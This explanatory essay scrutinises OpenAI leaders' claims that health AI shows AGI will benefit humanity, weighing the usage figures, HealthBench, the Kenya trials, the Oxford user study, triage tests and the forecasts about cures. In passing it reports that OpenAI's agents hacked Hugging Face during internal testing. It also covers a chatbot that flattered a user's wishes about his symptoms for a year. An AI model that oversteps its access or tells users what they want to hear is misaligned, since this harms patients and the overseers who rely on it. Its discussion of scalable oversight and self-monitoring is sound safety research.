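# How OpenAI's leaders present health as evidence that AGI will benefit humanity

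## OpenAI's mission and the place of health in it

OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. OpenAI's leaders often use health to explain what that benefit would look like. In May 2025, the company released HealthBench, a test of how well AI models answer health questions, and wrote that improving human health "will be one of the defining impacts of AGI", according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*.

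OpenAI's mission predates its health work. Its 2018 Charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". *The OpenAI Mission*, by cofounders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, used nearly the same wording a year later. OpenAI's 2023 essay *Planning for AGI and beyond* gave a plainer definition, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans". All of these definitions describe systems much more capable than a chatbot that can explain a blood test.

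OpenAI's Charter does not mention health. In the section on benefits, OpenAI promised to use its influence over AGI for the good of all and to avoid concentrating power. In the section on safety, it promised to do the research needed to make AGI safe and to stop competing with any careful project that came close to AGI first. The closest the Charter comes to justifying health products is a line in which OpenAI said it expected AI to affect society broadly before AGI arrives and promised to lead in areas that fit its mission and expertise. After restructuring its business, OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from the mission statement in its US tax filing. Fortune (2026) found the word in every earlier filing.

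### Singhal's argument

In February 2026, Karan Singhal, who leads OpenAI's work on health AI, gave a full account of why health belongs in the company's mission in *Universal Medical Intelligence*, an episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said he had believed since his undergraduate years that AGI would be a very big deal and would probably arrive within his lifetime. Someone who believes this can try to improve the outcome by working on safety or on benefits, and healthcare seemed to him the most obvious area for benefit.

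He then divided the mission into three parts: building and deploying AGI, preventing both near-term harms and those that the most advanced systems might cause, and making benefits happen. He called health "one of the most obvious and tangible ways those benefits can materialize".

Singhal thinks the third part of the mission, making sure that people benefit, needs a dedicated team even if a company builds AGI and keeps it safe. His reason dates from 2022, when he was at Google and moved to health full time. He saw what he called a capability overhang: language models could already do more than people in medicine used them for, or believed they could do. His first ambition was to persuade those people that such models might work. If benefits lagged behind capability then, they could also lag behind AGI, and somebody would have to build the products, run the studies and talk to regulators.

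Four months later, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, made a similar argument for the whole company in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). *Built for broad benefit* compared AI to the electrification of rural America. It noted that average lifespan rose by about 23 years over the twentieth century, and credited much of the gain to advances in healthcare, sanitation and living standards that electricity made possible or sped up. It listed OpenAI's three current goals as building an automated AI researcher, accelerating the economy, and giving everyone on Earth a personal AGI. Health is not one of these goals, but the plan uses it as an illustration, describing a person making sense of a medical bill or caring for an ageing parent.

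Lower down in the company, health is a goal in its own right. Singhal leads two teams, Health AI and AGI Benefits, according to the Foresight Institute's profile *Karan Singhal*, and the second is meant to extend tangible benefits across other fields. OpenAI's job advertisement *Research Engineer / Research Scientist, Health* places the Health team inside an organisation named Personal AGI and gives its mission as "to ensure AGI improves health for all humanity". The advertisement also repeats the HealthBench release's sentence about defining impacts. The new researcher would help establish that AI improves real health outcomes, and not only that it produces impressive answers or demos, which suggests OpenAI thinks it still has to show this.

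### Health as a setting for safety research

Singhal's second reason for choosing health concerns the harm-prevention part of the mission. When he joined OpenAI, about two years before the interview, he felt that much of the most ambitious research on alignment (the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend) took place in toy settings or on maths problems, where researchers got little feedback on whether an idea worked for anything that mattered. He thought a high-stakes field such as medicine would give them real problems, concrete feedback and a short-term incentive to do the work well.

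Singhal's main example is scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that are in some ways more capable than their supervisors. OpenAI uses physicians' judgements of its models' answers to test and train the models, which is straightforward as long as the physicians know better than the models. Singhal does not think models match doctors on every task, but he said they already outperform them on some narrow ones. On those tasks a physician's correction may be wrong, and a model that learns from it may get worse. The health team has therefore had to face a small version, with current systems, of a problem that alignment researchers expect to become much harder.

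He splits that problem into "rater scaling" and "value oversight". Rater scaling means getting good judgements from experts, perhaps with an AI that helps them find the faults in an answer. Value oversight means using a lot of computing power to train a model to hold the desired values, once those are known. He is somewhat encouraged that criticising an answer seems to be easier than producing one, so a model can monitor itself fairly well when it has access to its own written-out reasoning.

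The team also studies uncertainty. A doctor who sees three to five possible treatments may present only one, for clarity. A model could list them all and show how weak the evidence is for each, but only if its uncertainty is well calibrated. Over the very long term, Singhal puts most weight on a model's character, meaning whether it would do right by a patient when it has access to their records and the ability to act.

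This seems a sensible case for medicine as a testing ground. Medical experts disagree, and patients' outcomes sometimes eventually show who was right. Singhal joked in a later interview, which the Chinese outlet TMTPost described in *OpenAI健康板块负责人* in October 2026, that five doctors asked the same question may give eight answers. It is less clear how far the lessons apply beyond medicine. Alignment researchers worry most about systems that hide their aims or act for long periods with nobody checking, and a conversation about a lab result involves little of either. Singhal acknowledged that nobody fully understands how well a trusted but weaker model can align a stronger one. He described a research programme more than a set of findings.

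### The speakers and the products

Six people make most of the public case that health is evidence AGI will benefit humanity. They include Altman, who speaks for the company as chief executive, and Singhal, who speaks for its research and previously worked on the medical language model Med-PaLM at Google. Another is Nate Gross, OpenAI's vice president of health, who trained as a physician and co-founded Doximity, a network for medical professionals. Gizmodo reported in 2025 that Gross had joined OpenAI that June to lead its go-to-market strategy in healthcare.

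Fidji Simo, a former chief executive of Instacart, joined OpenAI in 2025 to run its applications and later held the title of CEO of AGI deployment. She went on medical leave in April 2026 after a relapse of postural orthostatic tachycardia syndrome (POTS), a chronic disorder of the autonomic nervous system (Axios, *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons*, 2026). On 9 July she announced that she would leave her full-time post for a part-time advisory role (Reuters, *OpenAI's AGI deployment chief Fidji Simo to step down after medical leave*, 2026). Brockman, OpenAI's president and a co-founder, took over most of her duties. His wife also has POTS (Forlini, *Former OpenAI exec Fidji Simo discusses her battle with POTS*, 2026).

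Kate Rouch was chief marketing officer until April 2026, when she left to recover from late-stage breast cancer. She had learned of the cancer about a year and a half earlier, just as she took the job. AdTech Today's *Kate Rouch Steps Down As OpenAI Chief Marketing Officer* (2026) quotes the post in which she explained this. Three of the six have therefore experienced serious illness themselves or in their closest family. That makes their conviction easy to understand, but it doesn't affect whether their claims are true.

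OpenAI's health releases came quickly after HealthBench appeared in May 2025. On 7 January 2026 the company announced ChatGPT Health, a part of ChatGPT where users connect medical records and health apps, and opened a waiting list for it (OpenAI, 2026, *Introducing ChatGPT Health*). Singhal told reporters that the groundwork had taken about two years (Goldman, 2026, *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Health in a push to become a hub*). ChatGPT for Healthcare, the version for hospitals and other health organisations, followed a day later. In April OpenAI launched GPT-Rosalind, a model for life-science research. On 23 July it began opening the consumer product to all US adults as Health in ChatGPT (OpenAI, 2026, *Launching Health in ChatGPT*). The company says this product is meant to support medical care, not replace it, and in January it also said that ChatGPT Health was not for diagnosis or treatment.

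### Two claims under one word

Singhal often says that his team wants to raise both the floor and the ceiling of human health. The floor stands for what can be called the access claim, that AI already brings medical knowledge to people who lacked it and will do so more and more cheaply. The ceiling stands for the cure claim, that more capable AI will discover new treatments and cure diseases. OpenAI makes both claims in one sentence of its job advertisement, and the word "health" covers both, so a listener can easily take support for one as support for the other.

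The access claim and the cure claim rest on different technology. The access claim is about a general chatbot that reads what a user types or uploads and answers in plain language. The cure claim is about systems that form hypotheses, analyse biological data and help to design or test drugs, and those systems depend on laboratories and clinical trials. People can check the access claim now by comparing patients who have the tool with patients who don't, to see whether they understand more, choose better or end up healthier. The cure claim will take years to settle because it requires a treatment that works in patients. Either claim could turn out true while the other fails. For example, a chatbot could spare millions of people an unnecessary appointment without ever contributing to a drug, and a research system could find a drug that most of the world can't afford.

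Singhal puts the two at different stages. He told his interviewer in October that "Move 37" discoveries were at a very early stage in medicine. The phrase refers to a move by the Go program AlphaGo that looked wrong to human experts and later proved brilliant. His medical example was a model that takes ten years of one person's health records and predicts a risk nobody could have predicted before. Such a prediction would still be some distance from a cure. Simo wants more than access. She told Forlini in August 2026 that "the real promise of AI has always been to cure disease."

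The two claims also differ in how much they depend on AGI. Chatbots already explain lab results without it, while the hope of curing many diseases depends much more on systems that don't yet exist. The claim about lab results is therefore easier to test today, but it offers less evidence about AGI.

### From a helpful chatbot to beneficial AGI

The full inference from health to the mission would be that ChatGPT helps patients today, AGI will be a more capable descendant of the same technology, and so AGI will benefit humanity. OpenAI's leaders do not explicitly argue this, and Singhal's three-part mission excludes it, because he treats preventing harm as a separate job from producing benefits. But the inference is easy to make when a speaker presents health as a visible example of the mission. At an OpenAI event in January, *Using AI to Navigate Health* (2026), Rouch said that the help she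 got from ChatGPT during her cancer treatment "really does bring the mission to life".

If the premise about patients holds, it would show that developers can train a general model to behave with some of the care of an expert in a field where mistakes hurt people. Singhal also reported that good behaviour has carried over to new situations better than researchers expected, at least in large models. This is probably the best link between good behaviour in today's chatbots and good behaviour in a future AGI, but he did not treat it as a guarantee. When Nathan Labenz, the podcast's host, asked him to imagine a model that can do a month of human work but has a very small chance, on any given run, of turning against its user in some bizarre way, Singhal answered that capabilities were rising fast while failures were falling fast, and that the combined effect was hard to predict.

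The inference has more serious weaknesses. Whether AGI is beneficial depends on its harms as well as its benefits, and success in one field is evidence only about the benefits. In 2023 OpenAI warned that AGI would bring serious risks of misuse, drastic accidents and social disruption. Altman and Pachocki added the danger that a few companies or governments might hold most of the power. A chatbot that answers health questions perfectly would barely change these risks. A long record of helpful conversations would also reveal little about the risk of a rare catastrophe, since the record would look the same until the catastrophe happened. And much of the chatbot's safety comes from having a person read the answer, who can then take it to a doctor. The Charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems, which would often work without that check.

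If current models already help patients, that is a reason to spread and improve those models. It is a reason to build AGI only if important health gains are out of reach without it, and that premise is part of the cure claim. Labenz accepts the benefits but resists the conclusion. He used AI models intensively during his son's cancer treatment and called such capabilities "a practically irrefutable argument for the upside of AI". In the same introduction, he said that human extinction remains possible and that he had signed a call to ban superintelligence.

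A high score on a health test would not have ruled out either of two problems OpenAI faced in 2026. That summer, it confirmed that its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, during internal testing (Fortune, 2026). In August it slowed the development and release of new models because of security and alignment concerns, according to *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model as It Detects Dark Signs* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). Work like the programme OpenAI announced in November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* provides more direct evidence about such problems. Under this programme, four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, examine the alignment of OpenAI's models and the safeguards and monitoring around them.

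## The claim that ChatGPT already widens access to medical knowledge

Simo made the fullest version of the access claim in *ChatGPT Health and what AI can do for a broken system*, an essay she published when ChatGPT Health launched in January 2026. It starts with her stay in hospital a year earlier. She had a kidney stone and developed an infection, for which a resident prescribed the usual antibiotic. Simo asked the nurse to wait while she checked the drug with ChatGPT, where she had already uploaded many of her records because of her chronic illness. ChatGPT flagged that the antibiotic could reactivate a serious infection she had had a couple of years before. The resident was relieved and agreed that the drug could have caused serious complications. She explained that she had about five minutes per patient and that the records weren't organised in a way that would reveal the risk.

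Simo then names four faults of health care and says how AI can help with each. Doctors are overloaded, and AI can take notes for them, keep up with research and explain results to patients in plain language. Records and specialist care are fragmented (she has seen more than 20 specialists for one disease), and AI can bring the information together. Care is expensive and hard to reach, especially in rural areas, and AI can help people when they can't see a doctor or when they need to deal with insurance and scheduling. Care is also reactive, and AI can give people daily help with diet, exercise and sleep.

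Simo presents the product as a response to the second of the four faults. Downloading files from several health systems and uploading them to ChatGPT is a nuisance, she writes, and "that's why today we're launching ChatGPT Health". This is a reasonable argument for a tool that imports records, but such a tool is a much narrower remedy than the four faults call for, since it does nothing about the price of care or the closure of rural hospitals. Simo concedes that AI doesn't replace expert care and can only make help easier to get. She also describes the product as a step towards making ChatGPT a personal "super-assistant", a commercial goal that has little to do with the faults.

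Altman had presented health in a similar way at the launch of GPT-5 in August 2025. He gave part of the livestream to Carolina Millon, who had learned in one week that she had three cancers. She described using ChatGPT to understand her biopsy report and later to think through a decision about radiotherapy that her doctors disagreed on.

### What the usage figures show

OpenAI's leaders usually begin with the number of people who ask ChatGPT about health. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported that more than 40 million people do so each day, and that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users do so each week. Singhal said 230 million a week on The Cognitive Revolution, and by July OpenAI was reporting more than 300 million. These numbers show enormous demand, but Singhal's covers "health and wellness-related queries", so it presumably includes requests for meal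 plans and gym routines as well as questions from people who had no doctor to ask.

OpenAI says that seven in ten US health conversations in ChatGPT happen outside normal clinic hours, a figure that seems directly relevant to access. It defines those hours as 8am to 5pm local time but doesn't say whether they include weekends. The table below shows what share of conversations would fall outside those hours if people used ChatGPT at a constant rate, first around the clock and then only while awake, assumed to be 7am to 11pm.

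| Clinic hours | Even use over 24 hours | Even use from 7am to 11pm |
|---|---|---|
| 8am to 5pm, every day | 62.5% | 44% |
| 8am to 5pm, weekdays only | 73% | 60% |

Waking hours are the fairer comparison, and against them the 70% figure does suggest that people turn to ChatGPT more when clinics are closed. The excess is 26 percentage points if OpenAI treated clinics as open every day, but only 10 if it treated them as open only on weekdays. Even the larger excess would be hard to interpret without the same split for other topics. If questions about recipes also cluster in the evening, the figure mostly reflects when people have free time. It also can't show whether the person needed a clinician, had tried to reach one, or got a good answer.

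OpenAI also reports over 580,000 health messages a week from "hospital deserts", places more than 30 minutes' drive from a general hospital. Its state figures for a sample month total only about 555,000, so one of the two periods is probably mislabelled. Hospital deserts also seem to account for little of the total. Their share is highest in Wyoming, at about 4%, and is 0.16% in California. People in cities can also lack care because of cost or long waits, but OpenAI's message counts don't identify them.

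### What a patient's story can establish

Simo's antibiotic story is good evidence that ChatGPT can catch a dangerous prescription, because the prescribing doctor confirmed the problem. *AI as a Healthcare Ally* includes other stories. Ayrin Santoso, in San Francisco, entered the symptoms of her mother in Indonesia, who had suddenly lost vision, and ChatGPT warned of a possible hypertensive crisis. Her mother checked her blood pressure, went to hospital and recovered most of her sight. Rich Kaplan, in Seattle, used ChatGPT to gather studies for an appeal after an insurer refused to pay for treatment, and he won.

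Stories like these can't show how often such things happen. With 300 million people asking health questions every week, something that happened to one user in a million would produce 300 stories a week. Harms at the same rate would be just as numerous but much harder to collect. A user who was wrongly reassured may die or never connect the answer with what followed, and one who was wrongly alarmed may remember only a wasted appointment. A company choosing stories for a launch has no reason to look for such cases.

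The people who tell these stories also tend to have advantages. Simo was in a hospital, with a nurse willing to wait, her records already uploaded and a doctor who could check the warning. Her case supports using ChatGPT as a second opinion more than it supports the claim that ChatGPT helps people who have no doctor to consult.

Nathan Labenz's account of his son's cancer treatment is more informative than most because he kept a rough count of when AI models disagreed with the doctors and who was right. During about a month in hospital, he found that the best models agreed with the attending oncologist on almost everything. They disagreed perhaps half a dozen times, mostly on minor points, and in hindsight he thought the doctors had probably been right about two-thirds of the time. He suspected that the doctors did better because they could see the boy's colour and breathing.

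### HealthBench

OpenAI created its HealthBench test to measure the quality of AI replies about health rather than rely on anecdotes. The test contains 5,000 realistic health conversations, some with patients and some with professionals. More than 250 physicians wrote about 49,000 criteria for judging the replies, such as whether a reply states a crucial fact, admits uncertainty, asks for missing information or sends the person to a doctor when necessary. An AI model grades the replies against these criteria. Singhal says that OpenAI compared this model with physicians and found that it graded better than the average physician.

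HealthBench has two smaller versions. HealthBench Consensus keeps criteria that several physicians agreed on, and HealthBench Hard keeps conversations that models handled worst. GPT-4o scored zero on HealthBench Hard when the test came out. By February 2026, Singhal said, OpenAI's best models had reached about 40% and competitors' models were in the 20% range. In July OpenAI announced, without giving scores, that every GPT-5.6 model had beaten GPT-5.5 on another version, HealthBench Professional.

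HealthBench is clearly better than earlier multiple-choice exams, and the gains are probably real. OpenAI also repeats questions many times and looks at the worst answer, which matters because millions of people use the product. But OpenAI designed the test, recruited the physicians and uses the health team's work to train its models, so the scores are weaker evidence than results from an outside evaluator would be.

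Singhal claims that if a model's HealthBench score rises and people are using that model, health will improve. HealthBench alone can't show this, because it grades replies to conversations that are already written and doesn't test what a real person would have typed, understood or done next.

### The trials in Kenya

Singhal responds to that gap with OpenAI's work with Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of training and a supervised internship. Penda built a tool called AI Consult, which used GPT-4o to read the clinician's notes during a visit. It showed a green, yellow or red signal, and if the signal was red, the clinician had to look before going on.

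*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits across 15 clinics. Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each clinic, so 57 had it and 49 did not. OpenAI then recruited 108 physicians to rate the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits, without telling them which visits had involved AI. In the main period of the study, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). That is about one diagnostic error avoided in every 18 visits and one treatment error in every 14.

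These are useful effects for a cheap tool, but some of the improvement may be in the paperwork, because the raters saw only the notes and AI Consult prompted clinicians to write fuller ones. However, raters also found fewer wrong prescriptions, which longer notes wouldn't easily explain. When two physicians rated the same visit, they agreed on whether it contained an error only moderately more often than chance. The benefit also depended on effort by Penda's managers. In the first month, before they began coaching clinicians to act on the alerts, the reductions were about 6% and 4%, too small to distinguish from zero. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis, and Singhal is a co-author.

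Patients did not report a clear benefit. Penda phoned them eight days after the visit, and 3.8% of those whose clinician had the tool said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% of other patients. The difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.23), and only about 39% of patients answered the call.

On the podcast, Singhal described the result as "a statistically significant improvement in diagnosis and treatment outcomes". The paper reports a statistically significant reduction in diagnosis and treatment errors, as judged from notes. "Outcomes" normally means what happened to patients, and Labenz took it that way, telling listeners in his introduction that the trial had found a significant improvement in patient outcomes. The paper explicitly reports that the trial found no such improvement. OpenAI was more careful in its own announcement, which gave the figures as reductions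 in errors.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later trial in the same network, designed to measure patient outcomes. The trial randomised 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms that brought a patient back, an unplanned move to emergency care, and death. Before adjustment, treatment failure occurred in 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) cites the adjusted figure as a "23% decrease".

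In the second trial, notes, diagnoses and treatment plans were again better, at a cost of four US cents per patient. An expert panel reviewed a sample of 1,000 red alerts and judged about 92% safe and appropriate, and about 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The researchers had planned the trial around a tool that would halve treatment failure, but they concluded that any real benefit is probably modest. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Penda's care was already good by local standards, and GPT-4o is now an old model, so a newer model might help more elsewhere.

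Neither trial tests the access claim directly. Every patient in them had already reached a clinician, and the AI never spoke to a patient.

### People using a chatbot on their own

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) studied a situation much closer to the one OpenAI's leaders describe. The Oxford-led team recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave them written medical scenarios to handle as if they were at home. Participants had to name the conditions that might be responsible and choose what to do, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

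Given the full scenario directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group chose the right action about as often as the people using the models, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

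In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message left out important information. The models mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but users often left it out of their final answer, perhaps because the models also made wrong suggestions. Two users described the symptoms of a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one was correctly advised to seek emergency care while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

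This is the most serious evidence against the access claim, because it distinguishes what a model can answer from what its user learns. Bean and colleagues also found that neither exam questions nor simulated patients predicted how real people would do, which is a reason for caution about HealthBench. But the study's participants weren't ill and had no records to upload, and although it appeared in February 2026, GPT-4o dates from 2024.

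OpenAI says it has since worked on the same faults. According to Singhal, ChatGPT once almost never asked follow-up questions about health and now does so much more often. In July the company said that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model free users get, had become better at asking for context and recognising when someone may need urgent care. Only a repeat of the Oxford experiment with a current model would show whether these changes are enough.

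Some newer work suggests that chatbot design can help. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) offered 5,960 US adults on the Google Health App either a chatbot with minimal instructions or one of two structured versions that guided them in preparing for an appointment. People who used the structured versions were more likely to feel prepared and confident about what to ask. But the study compared chatbots with each other, and feeling prepared doesn't show that people got better care.

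### Emergencies

The most widely reported test of ChatGPT Health concerned triage, the decision about how urgently someone needs care. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) wrote 60 cases for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* and submitted each in 16 variants, changing details such as the patient's race and whether a relative played down the symptoms. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 51.6% of emergencies, advising a doctor's visit within 24 to 48 hours when the patient should have gone straight to an emergency department.

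That percentage is 33 out of 64 responses, all from four versions of just two cases, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In a supplementary test of stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and aortic dissection, ChatGPT Health made no such errors in 128 responses. The result therefore shows a weakness with emergencies that build gradually, not an error rate for emergencies in general.

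The answer format may also have mattered. The prompts required an answer of one of four letters and didn't allow clarifying questions. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, ran the original cases through six other models because ChatGPT Health wasn't available in Australia. On the four emergency cases, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original prompt and 50% when they answered freely. All of the free-text "failures" still recommended same-day care, and many answers told patients to seek more urgent care if a certain sign was present. In a separate experiment on an asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 25 of 25 free answers but only 4 of 25 when it had to pick a letter. Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the headline rate isn't a stable finding. Their work doesn't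 show that ChatGPT Health is safe, because they didn't test it.

Another result from Ramaswamy and colleagues is harder to attribute to the letters. ChatGPT can show a banner with a crisis line to people who mention suicide. For a patient who had thought about taking a lot of pills, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt described only symptoms, but in none of 16 when the prompt also included normal laboratory results. It appeared in only four of 14 such cases. This is a fault in the product's safeguards, so testing other models can't confirm it or explain it away.

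More recent tests found lower error rates, though on different cases. In November 2026, *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* reported results for three models, each of which gave 150 answers to respiratory questions. ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 4.7% of all cases, including 4 of the 50 high-risk ones. Gemini 3.5 Flash under-triaged 8 of those 50, and Grok 4.1 under-triaged 11. Users may be unable to spot the bad answers. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots under-triaged 23 emergencies and expressed high confidence every time.

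### A lawsuit and a doctor's qualified support

Two days before OpenAI opened Health in ChatGPT to US adults in July 2026, Scott Winters, a 55-year-old former pastor from Florida, sued the company and Altman personally. Robert Wachter, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, who writes about AI in medicine, describes the case in *ChatGPT Health*.

For more than a year, Winters had talked to GPT-4o about groin pain, numbness in his thigh, dizziness and unstable blood pressure. The chatbot sometimes told him to seek medical help and sometimes discouraged it, often in religious language, and it advised him to spend much of his time reclining. In July 2025 he was taken to hospital with a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. The suit alleges that the advice to rest caused the embolism. It asks the court to halt OpenAI's consumer health products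 until independent auditors find them safe.

Wachter thinks the case may be the first lawsuit over a misdiagnosis caused by AI, but he doubts parts of it. He calls the link between reclining and the embolism clinically dubious in a man who could still walk. He thinks the chatbot's main fault was telling an emotionally invested user what he wanted to hear, more than making a diagnostic error. That would still be a failure of medical advice, and a test of single answers would probably miss it because the problem developed over a year of conversation.

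Wachter views the new product favourably. He had been reluctant to recommend general chatbots to patients because they lacked the patient's records and didn't ask questions as a doctor would, and he cites the Oxford study as confirmation. After connecting his own records, he asked about his cholesterol treatment and whether to take aspirin after a brief neurological event, given a previous bleed and a low platelet count. The aspirin answer closely matched the advice of two expert physicians. Wachter discloses that OpenAI has expressed possible interest in supporting a documentary based on his book. A more basic limit on his test is that he is a doctor. He knows which details matter and would notice a bad answer, and the Oxford participants had trouble with both.

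Wachter argues that AI tools should be compared with the care people can actually get, which may not include a doctor. This is the best case for the access claim, but the studies so far have hardly tested it, because Bean and colleagues' control group had the internet and Penda's patients had a clinician. Wachter also wants something like medical licensing for these tools, with checks on their training, performance, privacy and bias. He still tells anyone with new chest pain, new shortness of breath or weakness on one side of the body to put down the phone and get medical help immediately.

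## The claim that more capable AI will cure diseases

OpenAI's leaders have often said that more capable AI will cure diseases, which shows how firmly they believe it. Altman has also used the claim to argue for building data centres.

### What Altman and Brockman have predicted

In January 2025 Altman appeared at the White House with President Donald Trump to announce Stargate, a company that intended to spend $500 billion on AI infrastructure in the United States. According to Gizmodo's *Tech Billionaires Announce ‘Project Stargate’ With Trump, But Where’s Elon?*, Trump brought up cancer. Altman replied that as the technology progresses "we will see diseases get cured at an unprecedented rate", and mentioned cancers and heart disease, but gave no date. The written statement that Gizmodo quotes instead gave jobs, economic benefits, American leadership in AI and national security as reasons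 for the project.

On 23 September 2025, Altman wrote in his essay *Abundant Intelligence* that if AI stays on its expected path, "maybe with 10 gigawatts of compute, AI can figure out how to cure cancer." Compute is the computing power used to train and run AI. Companies often state it as the electrical power of the data centres.

He was more cautious in an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, which CNN posted in May 2026 under the bolder title *OpenAI's Sam Altman trusts AI will treat most diseases by 2035*. The interview seems to date from autumn 2025, since Altman describes ChatGPT as nearly three years old. When Swisher reminded him of his prediction that AI would cure or at least treat most diseases by 2035, he replied, "Treat, mitigate, something like that." He said he mostly had to rely on biologists and drug companies because the subject was "way out of my field of expertise".

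He omitted that caution on 1 June 2026, when he helped break ground for a data centre campus in Saline Township, Michigan. "This could very well turn into the site where cancer gets cured," he said, according to the Detroit television station WXYZ. The campus will have one gigawatt of compute, a tenth of the amount in his essay.

The New World's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman slaps down... OpenAI chief Sam Altman* (2026) accused Altman of an apparent U-turn on how soon health breakthroughs would come. Two months later, in October, he expressed a smaller hope, that AI would identify a candidate treatment for a major disease within the next couple of years, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Hopes AI Will Produce Disease Treatment Candidate Within Years*. He added that testing and review by the US Food and Drug Administration would take more time.

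Brockman gave a shorter timeline at the WSJ Tech event on 4 November. TechSpot's *OpenAI president says AI could make death a choice* (2026) quotes him as conceding that cures have become "a trope in this field", but predicting "real significant strides and impacts on biology, health, and curing of diseases" within 12 to 18 months. He also thought it possible that death would become a choice, though Jornal 24 Horas' *IA poderá ‘tornar a morte uma escolha’, prevê cofundador da OpenAI* (2026) reports that he expected this to take longer. On the podcast No Priors, he said AI could help sooner by matching patients to studies of existing treatments that they and their doctors can't find because the research is scattered across many papers. He accepted that new drugs would still need safety checks and clinical trials, according to 凤凰网's *布罗克曼称AI可帮患者匹配医学研究，但新药上市仍须临床试验* (2026).

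On 6 December, Altman was again ambitious about research and careful about medicine. He said that a year of AI-assisted work could match 100 to 1,000 years of scientific progress, and that some teams of AI agents could have 10,000 members, according to EconoTimes' *Sam Altman Says AI Could Compress Scientific Progress*. But he added that a drug candidate found within weeks would still need trials, manufacturing and approval, and that institutions might not absorb advances as quickly as machines produce them.

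Altman's recent predictions are therefore narrower than his first ones and easier to check. But a candidate for one major disease is a modest target, because drug companies name new candidates every year and most fail. Brockman's deadline falls between November 2027 and May 2028, but "strides and impacts" is vague enough that a good laboratory result might count.

### The argument for building compute

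*Abundant Intelligence* uses the forecast as a reason to build. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. More compute produces more capable models.
2. More capable models discover how to treat diseases.
3. Those discoveries become cures.
4. Too little compute would therefore cost the world cures or something equally valuable, so companies should build more of it.

Altman had argued in an earlier essay, *Three Observations*, that a model's intelligence "roughly equals the log of the resources used to train and run it". If so, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence. Going from one gigawatt to ten would give the same improvement as going from 0.1 to one, and the formula gives no reason to think that cancer becomes curable at ten gigawatts.

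If intelligence grows only as the logarithm of the resources spent on it, each equal gain costs ten times as much as the last, which alone would be a poor reason to keep spending. Altman therefore added that the social and economic value of intelligence rises "super-exponentially". If value rose only exponentially with intelligence, it would grow as a fixed power of resources. Super-exponential growth would eventually outpace any fixed power, so ever larger investments would pay off. The case for exponential spending depends on this claim about value, but Altman gives no data to support it.

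More compute generally improves models, but other changes can too. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that better handling of context and retained reasoning had raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public tasks of ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test, from 13.3% to 38.3%. The model itself had not changed, and it used one-sixth as many output tokens (the units of text a model produces).

*Abundant Intelligence* does not explain why the figure is 10 gigawatts. A gigawatt measures how fast a data centre uses energy, so an estimate of the computing needed to cure cancer would also have to include how long the machines run and how efficient they are. The number probably comes from a business deal. The day before the essay appeared, OpenAI and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a plan to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia's systems, and The Decoder's *Sam Altman says scaling up compute is the "literal key"* connects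 the essay to Nvidia's planned $100 billion investment. The Texas grid typically runs at roughly 80 gigawatts, about eight times as much, according to Fortune (2025).

### Curing cancer or tutoring every student

Altman wrote that the same 10 gigawatts could instead provide customised tutoring to every student on Earth. He argued that if compute is scarce, "we'll have to choose which one to prioritize". Nobody wants to make that choice, he wrote, so "let's go build".

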